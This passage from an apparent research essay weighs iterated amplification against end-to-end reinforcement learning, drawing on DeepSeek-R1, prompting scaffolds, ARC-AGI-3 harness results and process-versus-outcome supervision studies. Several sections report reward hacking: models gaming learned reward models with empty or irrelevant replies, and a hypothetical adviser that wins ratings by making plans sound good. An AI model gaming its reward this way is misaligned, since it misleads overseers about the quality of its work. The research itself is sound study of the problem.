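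Wentworth is right that companies are weak evidence here, because their employees have months or years to learn how the parts fit together. But the inefficiency of groups hurts amplification less than he suggests. One programmer guessed from experience that a team's speed grows with about the square root of its size, so that a hundred people work ten times as fast as one. Amplification could still work with a group like that, since it only needs several copies to do better than one. The main problem is that developers would have to run a hundred copies to get a tenfold gain, which supports the weak or middle conclusion better than the strong one.

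Another reply is that copies of one model don't have the conflicts of interest that people have. Economists often attribute the inefficiency of large organisations to their members' different goals. Employees may exaggerate their contributions or hide their mistakes. Copies that all have the goal of answering the question well would have no reason to do either.

Wentworth answered that organisations also struggle to move information around, even when everyone has the same goal. He had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly trusted each other, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another participant in the debate gave an example from a shared house during the COVID-19 pandemic. The housemates trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating rules about visits and takeaway food. They then agreed that each person would estimate the risk of infection from an activity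 and pay the house a set price for it, and most of the negotiation stopped. Nobody had been cheating, and the price helped because each person could see from it how much a risk would affect the others.

Shared goals would remove only one cause of failure, but copies of a model also have practical advantages over employees. They are cheap, so a tree could use most of its copies to check and criticise the work of others. And because one model plays every role, developers can design a careful procedure once and use it everywhere, while a company has to train every employee. Wentworth accepted this last point and added that if amplification depends on such procedures, researchers should make them central to their proposals and test them on people.

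Defenders of amplification also point to how many people it could imitate. If each answer draws on two subquestions, a hundred rounds of training imitate a tree of about 2^100 people, or roughly 10^30. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that size alone is no reason to expect this tree to be different.

The quality of the helpers is a better reason for hope. Each new player in the relay game started without having seen the problem, but helpers in a late round of amplification have learned from every earlier round, so H can give them much larger pieces of work. A helper might take on the whole laser, software and chip design as one question, and would then handle the awkward connections between the parts instead of H. Experiments with small groups of people can't test whether this works. It works only if the earlier rounds taught the helpers to handle such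 connections, and in those rounds H still had to split the work among weaker helpers.

Wentworth's evidence therefore makes a limit plausible for problems whose parts affect each other in ways nobody can foresee, but it is much less convincing for problems that divide cleanly. This is a difficulty for amplification, because people may be best at splitting the tasks where developers need their help least. Mathematics, for example, divides relatively well, but a program can also check the answers.

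### Whether a stronger rival exists, and who would adopt it

Premise 4 is easy to accept for chess. The network's developers could let two versions play 60,000 games and count the results, without asking whether a person would score any position the same way. A rival trained on mathematics or programming can similarly use automatic checks.

For economic policy, the rival needs a training signal too. It could learn from people's ratings, but then it is limited by what the raters can recognise. It could learn from something easy to measure, such as next year's growth, but that could lead to reward hacking. Either way, the rival avoids the human way of splitting the task but still has a different human limit. It could avoid both if it learned good judgement on tasks with reliable checks and applied it to tasks without them. Premise 4 depends heavily on how well this works.

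Whether premise 4 holds may also depend on the date. A participant in the debate about Wentworth's critique described a common pattern in which machines start out worse than people, then people and machines do best together, and finally machines become so good that human suggestions only make the results worse. The participant thought chess, Go, image-making and poetry had reached different points in this sequence. Amplification would have its best chance in the middle stage, and premise 4 would become true of a field once human suggestions stopped helping.

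As for premise 5, Stockfish's developers had an easy decision because the network was clearly stronger and switching to it put nobody at risk. Companies that build general AI systems also have to consider regulators, customers who want to understand the advice they receive, and the damage an unsafe system could do. They might choose a somewhat weaker system for these reasons, especially if the gap is small or temporary.

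Buyers may also be unable to tell which system is stronger. Suppose a city is choosing between two AI advisers on public transport. One learned by amplification, and the other learned to produce plans that residents rate highly and has become good at making plans sound attractive. The second adviser will probably do better in a trial that relies on ratings, and the city may not find out for ten years that that adviser's plans are worse. Amplification would then lose to a rival that only looked stronger, even though premise 4 is false.

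## Hand-built reasoning procedures and the models that overtook them

In 2022 and 2023, researchers got better answers from language models by writing procedures for breaking a problem into steps. From late 2024, models that learned to reason by trial and error, through training on results, outperformed these procedures, at least in mathematics and programming. This is the best recent evidence for premise 4, that a rival without the human limit exists, but it is weaker evidence against amplification itself.

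### Procedures that people wrote

The simplest procedure, chain-of-thought prompting, is to ask a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Sometimes adding the words "think step by step" is enough. Researchers soon added more structure.

Least-to-most prompting has two stages. The model first lists easier subquestions, following a few human-written examples. It then answers them in order, with the earlier answers included in the prompt. Suppose Maria buys three pens at £2 each and three notebooks at £5 each, and pays with a £50 note. To find her change, the model works out what the pens cost (£6), what the notebooks cost (£15) and what she owes (£21), and then subtracts to get £29.

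Tree of thoughts adds a search. To make 24 from 1, 4, 7 and 8, for example, an ordinary program prompts the model to suggest several first moves and then to judge how promising each one looks. Adding 7 and 8 leaves 1, 4 and 15, which cannot make 24, so the program drops that branch. Subtracting 4 from 7 leaves 1, 3 and 8, and 3 × 8 × 1 is 24. The model proposes and judges the moves, but people decided to use a search, how wide to make it and when it should backtrack.

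Other researchers built agents by putting a language model inside a scaffold, which is software that determines when to call the model and what to do with its output. AutoGPT, from 2023, became famous while it still did not work well. It took a goal from the user, had the model write a list of tasks, carried one out, then gave the model the result and prompted it for the next step.

Voyager, from the same year, played Minecraft and did much better. Its scaffold described the game state in text. The model proposed a task, wrote code to carry it out and checked whether the code had worked, and the scaffold saved successful programs for later use. Voyager's developers removed parts of the scaffold one at a time and found that the parts did matter.

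None of these methods changed the model. The human knowledge was in the prompts and the surrounding program, so anyone could use the methods without paying for training.

### Training on final answers

OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering, but published little about the training. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero and its more polished successor, R1. It later described both in *Nature*, in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), and the paper's supplement gives most of the training design.

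DeepSeek started from a base model that had learned to predict text from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages and e-books. It gave R1-Zero no worked solutions to imitate. Training repeated four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, each with its own reasoning.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the model's code on test cases. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
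3. The program works out how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of its group.
4. Training makes everything the model wrote in the better answers more likely, and everything in the worse answers less likely.

For answer i with reward r_i, the score in step 3 is:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes 16 answers and four are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every answer is average and training has nothing to reinforce. The method therefore needs a model that already gets some of the answers right.

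The questions included 26,000 from mathematics, 17,000 from programming competitions, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. Nobody told the model how to divide a problem or judged its steps. This stage took about 101,000 hours of processor time, which DeepSeek priced at $202,000, not counting the far larger job of training the base model.

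R1-Zero improved most on hard problems. On the most difficult of five levels in MATH, a collection of competition problems, its accuracy rose during training from about 55 to 90 per cent. On the level below, it rose from 78 to 95 per cent. By the end of training, R1-Zero solved 77.9 per cent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. The average human entrant solved 37.8 per cent, and DeepSeek-V3, made from the same base model by conventional methods, solved 39.2 per cent.

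The model also changed how it worked, using words such as "mistake", "verify" and "however" five to seven times more often. The word "wait", which often marks a change of mind, was almost absent early in training and became common only after about 8,000 training steps.

The DeepSeek team had deliberately skipped the human examples because it thought that people's written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts a model needs, and that imitating them could stop a model from finding better strategies. This is close to Sutton's view that built-in knowledge holds systems back. Scale also mattered, since in early trials the same kind of training brought no meaningful gain on AIME problems for models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), while models with 32 billion or more improved substantially.

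Hand-written procedures could not close the gap. One of them, majority voting, samples many answers and takes the most common. With 64 samples, it raised the AIME score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent, while o1 scored 79.2 per cent. On 366 problems from other competitions held in 2024, voting over 16 samples barely helped GPT-4o, even though it wrote more text in total than R1. DeepSeek argues that separate samples can't build on each other, whereas a model can go back and correct an error within a long chain of thought.

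GPT-4o and R1 differ in many ways besides reasoning training, so these comparisons exaggerate the effect of that training. Voting, a simple procedure that contains no knowledge of mathematics, also raised R1's AIME score from 79.8 to 86.7 per cent, so such procedures can still improve a model that reasons well.

DeepSeek also tried a more structured training method inspired by AlphaGo. It had the model mark its reasoning steps with tags, searched over possible steps using a second model to estimate which were promising, and trained both models on the results. Text can continue in vastly more ways than a game of Go, so the team limited how many continuations the search could try, but the model then sometimes got stuck on a mediocre solution. The second model was also hard to train well. DeepSeek gave up on this method, as it did on rewarding individual steps, but warned that its failures do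 not show that such methods can't work.

### A forecast from 2023

Before this happened, Christiano, one of the inventors of amplification, publicly disagreed with Oliver Habryka, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, about whether it would. The disagreement arose from Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), which argues that agents made of language models are unusually safe if people can understand the parts and what passes between them. Each step is then something a person would approve of, developers don't need to define a measurable goal, and they can reach a given level of ability with weaker models. Christiano expected the bitter lesson to apply strongly to the alternative, optimising a system end to end by rewarding its overall result and letting training determine everything in between.

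Habryka doubted that developers would keep building agents from such parts. He said that splitting tasks in ways people understand improved performance on almost nothing, and that AutoGPT did not really work. He expected more end-to-end reinforcement learning in complicated environments, and thought it would make a big difference. Christiano guessed that end-to-end optimisation would make "at most marginal differences in efficacy", probably smaller than those from training on human ratings. He also offered to bet on continued widening of the gaps between a model's immediate answers, its answers after a chain of thought and its answers with tools.

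Habryka was right about end-to-end training in mathematics and programming. R1-Zero solved twice as many AIME problems as DeepSeek-V3, which came from the same base model but had been through conventional fine-tuning. However, R1-Zero trained on single questions rather than in the complicated environments Habryka had in mind, so its results confirm only part of his forecast.

Christiano was right that the gaps would widen. Another participant in the discussion later pointed to early results in which larger models gained more from both chains of thought and tools. Reasoning models then made the gap for chains of thought much larger. On the 366 competition problems, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem and solved 61.8 per cent, while GPT-4o wrote an average of 711 and solved 24.7 per cent. But the gap grew partly because of the end-to-end training that Christiano had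 expected to matter little. In 2023 he thought models had learned to use chains of thought almost entirely by copying people rather than by finding new strategies through reinforcement learning.

Christiano's and Habryka's views on elaborate scaffolds were closer than they sounded. Christiano had no strong view about complex decompositions unless models ran short of space in their context window. Habryka accepted Voyager as a good example of a scaffold that helped, but he suspected that a company like OpenAI would get the same result mostly through reinforcement learning and then add a lighter scaffold that mattered less.

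Habryka also predicted that the written chain of thought would become a less faithful record of how a model reaches its answers. R1-Zero partly supports this prediction, since it mixed languages in its reasoning and its text was sometimes chaotic. DeepSeek tested a remedy on a 7-billion-parameter model by adding a reward for staying in one language. The model's language stayed consistent and its mathematics scores held up, but it did slightly worse at programming. This is a small, measured example of readability making a model less competitive. The experiment doesn't settle Habryka's prediction, however, because the readability of a model's reasoning doesn't establish whether it is faithful.

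Christiano also thought that agents made of understandable parts might become as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared. This forecast has not been properly tested, because leading developers turned to end-to-end training instead. Their experience with reward hacking therefore gives little evidence about the agents he described.

### How far the result reaches

Least-to-most prompting resembles an amplification step in that it splits a question, answers the parts and combines the results, but it has no distillation step, so splitting one question doesn't make the model better at the next. It also uses the same set of examples for every problem, whereas in amplification H can split each question differently and the helpers improve every round. Reasoning models therefore overtook a much weaker method than the one Christiano and colleagues proposed.

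The comparison was also unequal, because someone could write a good prompt in an afternoon, while R1-Zero had 101,000 hours of processor time. A fair test would use the same amount of computation to train two copies of the same base model, one on answers that people had helped to produce by splitting questions into parts, and the other with rewards for correct answers. Of DeepSeek's experiments, its failed attempt at search is the closest to this test, but the structure of that search came from Go programs rather than from people who understood the problems.

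DeepSeek's results are more encouraging about distillation. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate 800,000 examples, most of them collected from DeepSeek's reasoning models, and it scored 72.6 per cent on the AIME. The same base model scored 47.0 per cent after more than 10,000 steps of its own reinforcement learning. A weaker model can learn a great deal by copying a stronger system, as amplification requires. Building that stronger system from a person and copies of the weaker model is harder.

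A larger limitation is that R1-Zero's gains came on tasks where a program could check the answers. The table compares R1-Zero with V3 and with R1, which was further trained on human-checked examples and with rewards for helpfulness. The Codeforces row shows the share of human competitors that each model outperformed, and all other figures are percentages.

| Test | What it measures | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
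|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | Competition mathematics | 43.2 | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| Codeforces | Competition programming | 58.7 | 80.4 | 96.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval | Following instructions about format | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard | Open-ended requests, judged by a model | 85.5 | 53.6 | 92.3 |
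| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Open-ended requests, judged by a model | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero scored higher than V3 on all four tests of mathematics, programming and science, but much lower on the other three. So Christiano's guess that end-to-end training would matter less than training on human ratings was wrong for competition mathematics, but R1-Zero's results alone are no reason to reject it for open-ended writing. R1 did well at both after DeepSeek brought human input back into training.

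To reward human preferences, the DeepSeek team trained a separate model to score helpfulness and used its scores as rewards. In one run the scores kept rising while the trained model's success on Codeforces problems fell, a case of reward hacking. The team concluded that reinforcement learning works only as well as the check that determines the reward, and that comparing an answer with a known correct one does not extend well to long or subjective writing. Premise 4 therefore has strong support for tasks with reliable checks, but the tasks that amplification was meant for usually lack them.

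R1-Zero also drew on human reasoning. Its reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers instead of teaching the model to follow reasoning examples that people had selected, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). But the base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including many examples of people reasoning through problems. DeepSeek says this is why the base model could produce plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could then select among. Some of the web pages in its training data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

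To check whether the method depended on copying earlier reasoning models, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, before o1. The trained model solved 22.3 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems and 18.1 per cent of the 2025 ones. The version fine-tuned to follow instructions solved 7.9 and 4.6 per cent. So the gains did not require examples from o1, though they may still have required examples from people. The model's specialised training in mathematics may also explain why it improved when DeepSeek's other small models did not.

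Reinforcement learning could thus have strengthened human ways of splitting problems that were already in the model, such as trying a simple case first or checking an answer by another route. Rogers's point about language models applies here, since the knowledge came from people even though no researcher wrote it into a procedure. This weakens the claim that human ways of reasoning are a limit. But the model learned when to use these methods better than the prompt writers could specify, which still counts against writing them down as fixed rules.

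Readers should also be careful not to read too much into how human the finished models sound. DeepSeek had people rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, used a language model to rewrite more of it the same way, and trained R1 on the results. R1 uses "I" far more often than R1-Zero does. DeepSeek chose this style to please users, and acknowledged that it might lead them to trust the model more than they should.

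### What surrounds the model in late 2026

By late 2026, reinforcement learning had become a standard part of building leading models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and reports a score of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics. Developers still put software around their models, now usually called a harness, to manage the model's tools, memory and context (the text it can see at one time).

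Harnesses can change scores a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, whose rules and goals the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. *Results*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the test, lists a score of 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model needed a special setup, the "provider adapter", to achieve this. Without the adapter, it scored about 30 points lower.

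The adapted setup doesn't tell the model how to break up the games, so those 30 points aren't good evidence for human-structured decomposition. ARC Prize's report on the previous version of the model, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, describes both setups. The standard setup gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward whatever notes it writes for itself. The adapted setup keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises the conversation when it grows too long (compaction).

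In July, OpenAI had found that the official harness was lowering the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that was doing surprisingly badly at the games. At that time, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI trains its models with both features, so the official harness was also testing the model in unfamiliar conditions.

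GPT-6 Astra showed a similar gap in September. At its highest reasoning setting, it scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 98.6 per cent with the adapter, which cost about two-thirds as much to run. ARC Prize also tested it with the reasoning setting at "none", which should leave little hidden reasoning for the adapter to keep. The adapter still raised the score from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent, so much of the benefit probably comes from how the adapter handles a long conversation.

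The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* draws the opposite conclusion in its title. The harness clearly accounted for the difference between the two scores, but it supplied memory, and the model still had to discover the rules, choose goals and plan its moves. ARC Prize has good reason to keep publishing both results because, as it told The Decoder, a standard approach makes comparisons between companies fair. For the bitter lesson, the gap mainly shows that a model can lose much of its ability when the software around it discards what it has learned. Sutton could accept a general memory as a meta-method.

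A result from Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, may be a stronger case for human engineering. Strands Agents reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 model scored 99.95 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the Strands harness, the software around the model, compared with an official score of 30.16 per cent. Such software can evidently make up for a large difference in ability between models. The result would support human-structured decomposition only if the harness contained a method for splitting up the games, and not just better memory and tools. Extra structure has not always helped, however. ARC Prize (2026) found that the best run of one prize-winning entry to an ARC-AGI-3 competition had all the extra machinery switched off.

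Some engineers have drawn the same lesson for harnesses generally. Huxiu's *AI竞争胜负手转向Harness* (2026), a Chinese report on a talk at Y Combinator, recommends writing fewer steps into a harness and providing more resources. It describes an agent that played the factory-building game Factorio for seven days, used 633 subagents, and could continue from its saved state after a serious mistake. Engineers gave it storage and the ability to delegate, as they do with recursive language models, which can call copies of themselves on parts of a long text. The report also mentions systems that improve their own prompts or harness code, so machines are starting to do some of the harness design too.

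ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in a harness where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, the model first wrote a program for finding a path. It then added one for combat and one for predicting the patrols, and used another to check its predictions against the game. In Voyager, people had designed the cycle of proposing tasks, writing code and saving what worked, whereas GPT-6 Astra was given a place to run code and divided the game into parts itself.

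A person can follow that division easily, although the scoring didn't require it. The notes Astra kept in the standard setup are harder to read. One plan consists of "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which ARC Prize could translate into changes to coloured mechanisms in the game. An overseer who didn't already understand the game would struggle to judge whether the plan was good.

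## Feedback on steps compared with feedback on results

An overseer who can't follow a model's plan can still check whether the plan worked. Amplification does not use that check, because H never learns how the advice turned out. Researchers have tested process supervision, a training signal closely related to amplification's.

### Ought's case for judging the process

In 2022, Ought gave two reasons to supervise steps. First, results for some tasks come too late or cost too much to collect, as with the long-term effects of a vaccine or a law. AI systems improve fastest where feedback is quick, such as at keeping people watching videos, and Ought wanted them to become just as good at planning and policy. Second, systems trained on results can learn to hack their reward, which could eventually include tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions.

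One of its examples is an AI adviser for a business. Developers could train the adviser on the returns from past trades, product launches and hiring decisions. Or they could train it to imitate decisions that looked good in advance to a human supervisor, who used AI tools to examine each one thoroughly. A mixed version would imitate the supervisor but use a prediction of long-term results to choose between options that looked equally good.

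Ought admitted that the history of machine learning was "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning". It explained that any system made of understandable parts will almost always score higher if people adjust all the parts to improve its measured overall performance, but the parts will gradually stop doing the jobs that people gave them.

A system of understandable parts might resist this if one part reviewed such adjustments and rejected any that blurred the parts' roles. Ought thought this protection was fragile because it works for only one system at a time and requires a fairly sharp line between parts with a clear role and parts without one. Ought had more hope that people would switch to process supervision for important uses once early advanced systems had caused trouble. Process supervision would have to perform well enough by then.

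### Two experiments in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison in 2022, using a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems on which the model gives the wrong number, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems on which the reasoning still contains a wrong step. In one problem, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" but still reached the right answer, 12.

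For outcome supervision, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. The researchers kept those with the right final answer, trained the model on them and repeated the process. This is expert iteration, the cycle of search and imitation that AlphaGo Zero also used. For process supervision, the model imitated complete solutions written by people.

The researchers also trained reward models, which score solutions so that the system can pick a good one from the 96. They trained one kind only on whether final answers were right. They trained the other on 9,856 labels for individual steps, which came from people marking the first serious mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Without a reward model, the system gave its most common answer. All figures in the table are percentages.

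| How the model learned | How the system chose an answer | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right answers | Most common answer | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitating human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Rewards for right answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1 | 3.5 |

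Training on results gave almost as many right answers and required much less writing, since a final answer takes one to four tokens and a full solution takes hundreds, but the reasoning was worse. The trace error figures are rough because the graders often disagreed. The 19.8 per cent in the first row falls to 7.9 if both graders must object to a step, and rises to 31.7 if one objection is enough.

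Unexpectedly, the reward model trained on answers agreed with the human labels for steps 85 per cent of the time, but with the labels it had learned from only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier for a model to recognise a bad step than to work out the answer. Using this reward model's scores for reinforcement learning, instead of rewarding right answers directly, cut trace error from 12.4 to 5.5 per cent without any human labels for steps. The two best models in the study both started from human solutions. One then learned from the answer-trained reward model and the other from the step-trained one, and they did about equally well.

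They warned that this finding is more likely in mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right number. In other fields a bad step can score well, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied. They recommended rewarding results where a reliable and complete measure exists, and rewarding steps elsewhere.

Process supervision also demands more from people. A program can improve the layout of a computer chip by measuring its area and power use, but judging each design step takes an expert in chip layout. People would have to understand much more than they do now for process supervision to be competitive in general, and Uesato and colleagues named amplification as one way to help them. So amplification, itself a form of process supervision, could also provide the judgments that process supervision needs.

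In May 2023, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reported a better result for feedback on steps. Hunter Lightman, Karl Cobbe and their colleagues used the harder competition problems in MATH and collected about 800,000 human labels for steps, about eighty times as many as Uesato and colleagues. A language model wrote many solutions to each problem, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. The reward model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78 per cent of a representative sample of problems. It beat the model trained on results, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

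OpenAI described this as a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better, at least in mathematics, so developers would have no reason to avoid it. But the experiment used reward models only to choose between finished solutions. No model was being trained to write steps that would score well, so there was little opportunity for reward hacking. The 800,000 labels also required human work, although the team reduced it by having people label the most informative solutions.

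### Why DeepSeek gave up on step rewards

While developing R1, DeepSeek tried rewarding steps during training, and *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* lists this among its unsuccessful attempts. In general reasoning, it is hard to say where one step ends and the next begins. Steps are also hard to label, since models do it unreliably and people can't label enough of them. Finally, when a learned model gives the rewards, the model in training learns to hack them, and retraining the reward model takes more computation. DeepSeek still considered such reward models useful for choosing between finished answers, the use OpenAI had tested.

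People who agree on where steps begin and end must still agree on what makes a step correct. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) found no formal definition in earlier work and proposed that the final answer is right if every step is correct and wrong if any step is incorrect. Under these rules, a step is correct if at least one correct solution contains it.

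This definition doesn't suit reasoning models. R1-Zero often makes a mistake, writes "wait" and corrects itself. Under the two rules, the mistake counts as a correct step because a solution containing it ended with the right answer. A person marking the same solution might well call the step wrong, and training on that label would discourage the model from trying an idea and then checking it.

Self-correction caused DeepSeek a related problem. A common form of reinforcement learning uses a second model, usually about as large as the one being trained, to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. As the chain of thought gets longer, the model being trained is more likely to revise or contradict what it wrote earlier, which makes the final reward harder to predict. This is one reason DeepSeek compared whole answers within a group, which requires no such prediction.

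### Attempts to revive step rewards

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blamed much of the reward hacking on the way training adds up scores. Reinforcement learning usually gives step t credit for its own score and all later ones:

G_t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_n

Suppose a solution begins with a plan that scores 0.9, continues with a sensible set-up that scores 0.8, and ends with a wrong calculation that scores −0.5. The three steps get credits of 1.2, 0.3 and −0.5. Training makes the plan more likely and the calculation less likely, although the model needs to calculate to solve the problem. In the experiments, models learned to write preliminary thoughts without ever reaching a solution, and training collapsed after about 25 updates.

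Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, uses the lowest score instead of the sum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get zero. In the example, all three steps get the same score, −0.5, much as they would if the model were rewarded only for a right answer.

The researchers trained a reward model on OpenAI's 800,000 labels and used it to train three small models. The base version of one, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged 39.5 per cent on five mathematics tests. Training with rewards for right answers raised this to 48.3 per cent, while training with PURE's step rewards instead raised it to 49.3 per cent. On one of the tests, methods with step rewards needed about 30 per cent as many updates to reach the same accuracy.

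This success was temporary. After 270 updates, the step scores kept rising while the share of right answers fell sharply. The model had begun to give replies like "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or empty ones. The reward model processes text from left to right, so it scored these replies highly without any information that no solution would follow. Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every run that relied on step rewards alone.

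The best result, 53.3 per cent, came from combining step rewards with rewards for right answers on a tenth of the problems. That was five points higher than with rewards for right answers alone, but nine-tenths of the lead came from one test, AMC23. On the other two models, the combination led by about three or four points. Checking answers wasn't completely safe either. In one run with both kinds of reward, a model started writing long, repetitive solutions that the checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. *VeriGate* (2026) still describes learned step rewards as a risky main training signal, because models can exploit errors in those rewards.

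Another method, PRIME, needs no labels for steps. It builds on a technique from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which trains a scoring model by comparing it with a fixed reference model. The reward for a complete answer y is:

r(y) = β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Here π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the scoring model and the reference model give to the answer, and β is a constant. Training raises r(y) for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones. A model calculates the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm turns r(y) into a sum with one term for each token. Those terms can serve as rewards for small pieces of the reasoning without anyone having to label the pieces.

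The resulting scoring model beat a strong baseline that estimated the quality of steps by search, and it used less than a thirty-eighth as much training data. Adding the baseline's step labels did not improve it further. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME keeps updating such a scoring model during training and combines its rewards with the usual reward for a right answer. In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, a model trained with PRIME averaged 48.9 per cent, compared with 48.0 for one trained with only the right-answer reward.

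PRIME keeps step-level rewards but drops human judgement about steps. It will reward a bad step that regularly leads to right answers, so it offers little of the protection against gaming that Ought wanted. Its performance fits the bitter lesson quite well, since it replaced human labels with learning from results and did no worse.

### What the theorem compares

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* gives a mathematical reason why step labels may be unnecessary. A learner that knows only the total reward for each past attempt at a task can look for a rule that scores individual steps, so that the scores in each attempt add up as closely as possible to its total. It can then use those scores as the missing step rewards and continue as if someone had supplied them.

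The theorem limits how wrong the filled-in rewards can be about the average total reward of a new strategy. Apart from a constant factor, the error is at most:

n^(3/2) · √( C · log(M/δ) / |D| )

|D| is the number of past attempts, M is the number of scoring rules the learner considers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The true scoring rule has to be among the M candidates.

C measures how well the past attempts cover the new strategy. It is the largest ratio, across every action in every situation, of how often the new strategy takes the action to how often the past attempts did. The guarantee is useful only if C is not too big. Suppose a walk has 20 junctions, and both paths from each junction lead to the next one. If past walkers chose at random, half of them turned right at any given junction. A new strategy of always turning right does so twice as often, so C is 2, even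 though only about one past walker in a million turned right at all 20 junctions. Researchers had suspected that learning from totals requires data that cover whole routes, which could take exponentially more attempts. The theorem proves that covering the individual turns is enough.

The proof relies on routes that cross. A learner might score one step too high and a later step too low, and the total would still look right. But if many routes pass through the same junction, the data pair each beginning with several endings, so errors that cancel on one route will show up on another.

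When a language model writes text, however, its situation at any point is everything written so far, so routes that begin differently never meet. The paper acknowledges that in this case coverage of single actions amounts to coverage of whole texts. If the walk were a text with 20 binary choices, C would rise from 2 to about a million. The theorem applies better to tasks such as robot control, where the robot can reach the same position in many ways.

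The paper describes outcome supervision as no harder "up to polynomial factors" in n, the number of steps, but these factors can be large. With n^(3/2) in the formula, a task with ten times as many steps could need a thousand times as many attempts for the same guarantee. This is an upper limit, and the actual number may be lower.

For amplification, the theorem's most important assumption is that the result equals the sum of the true step rewards. Process and outcome supervision then optimize the same goal and differ only in how detailed the feedback is. The theorem doesn't apply if nobody can observe the result, or if the measured result differs from what people want. Those are the situations in which Ought and Christiano wanted people to judge steps.

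The paper also proves that developers can turn results into step rewards if they can let a model continue from any point and see the result. They should score each step by how much it improves the expected result over what the model would typically achieve from the point before that step. Using the expected result as the reward can lead to a worse strategy.

### Credit for subtasks that people wrote

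Human structure can still help a model learn from results. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which people write a fixed list of subtasks for each kind of task and decide how much each subtask matters. After an attempt, the model grades itself from 1 to 5 on every subtask and identifies the turn that decided how that subtask went.

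These grades divide up the reward but cannot increase it. If an attempt earns a total reward R and gets grade g_k on subtask k, that subtask's share is:

r_k = R · (g_k − 1) / (sum of (g_j − 1) over all subtasks j)

Suppose two attempts at a science experiment each earn a reward of 0.4. In the first, the model gathered the right equipment (grade 5) but misread the result (grade 1). In the second, the grades were reversed. Ordinary training treats the two attempts the same because their rewards are equal. With the formula, the first attempt earns 0.4 for equipment and nothing for interpretation, and the second earns the opposite. Training can then reinforce the turns in the first attempt where the model gathered equipment and discourage those where it misread the result.

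Terzolo and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on four tasks. Their method scored 11.5 points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning on ScienceWorld, a text-based world for science experiments, and 9.8 points higher on FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes. On the other two tasks, which involved searching for information, the gains were too small to distinguish from noise. The method helped where attempts were long, or where they went well on some subtasks and badly on others.

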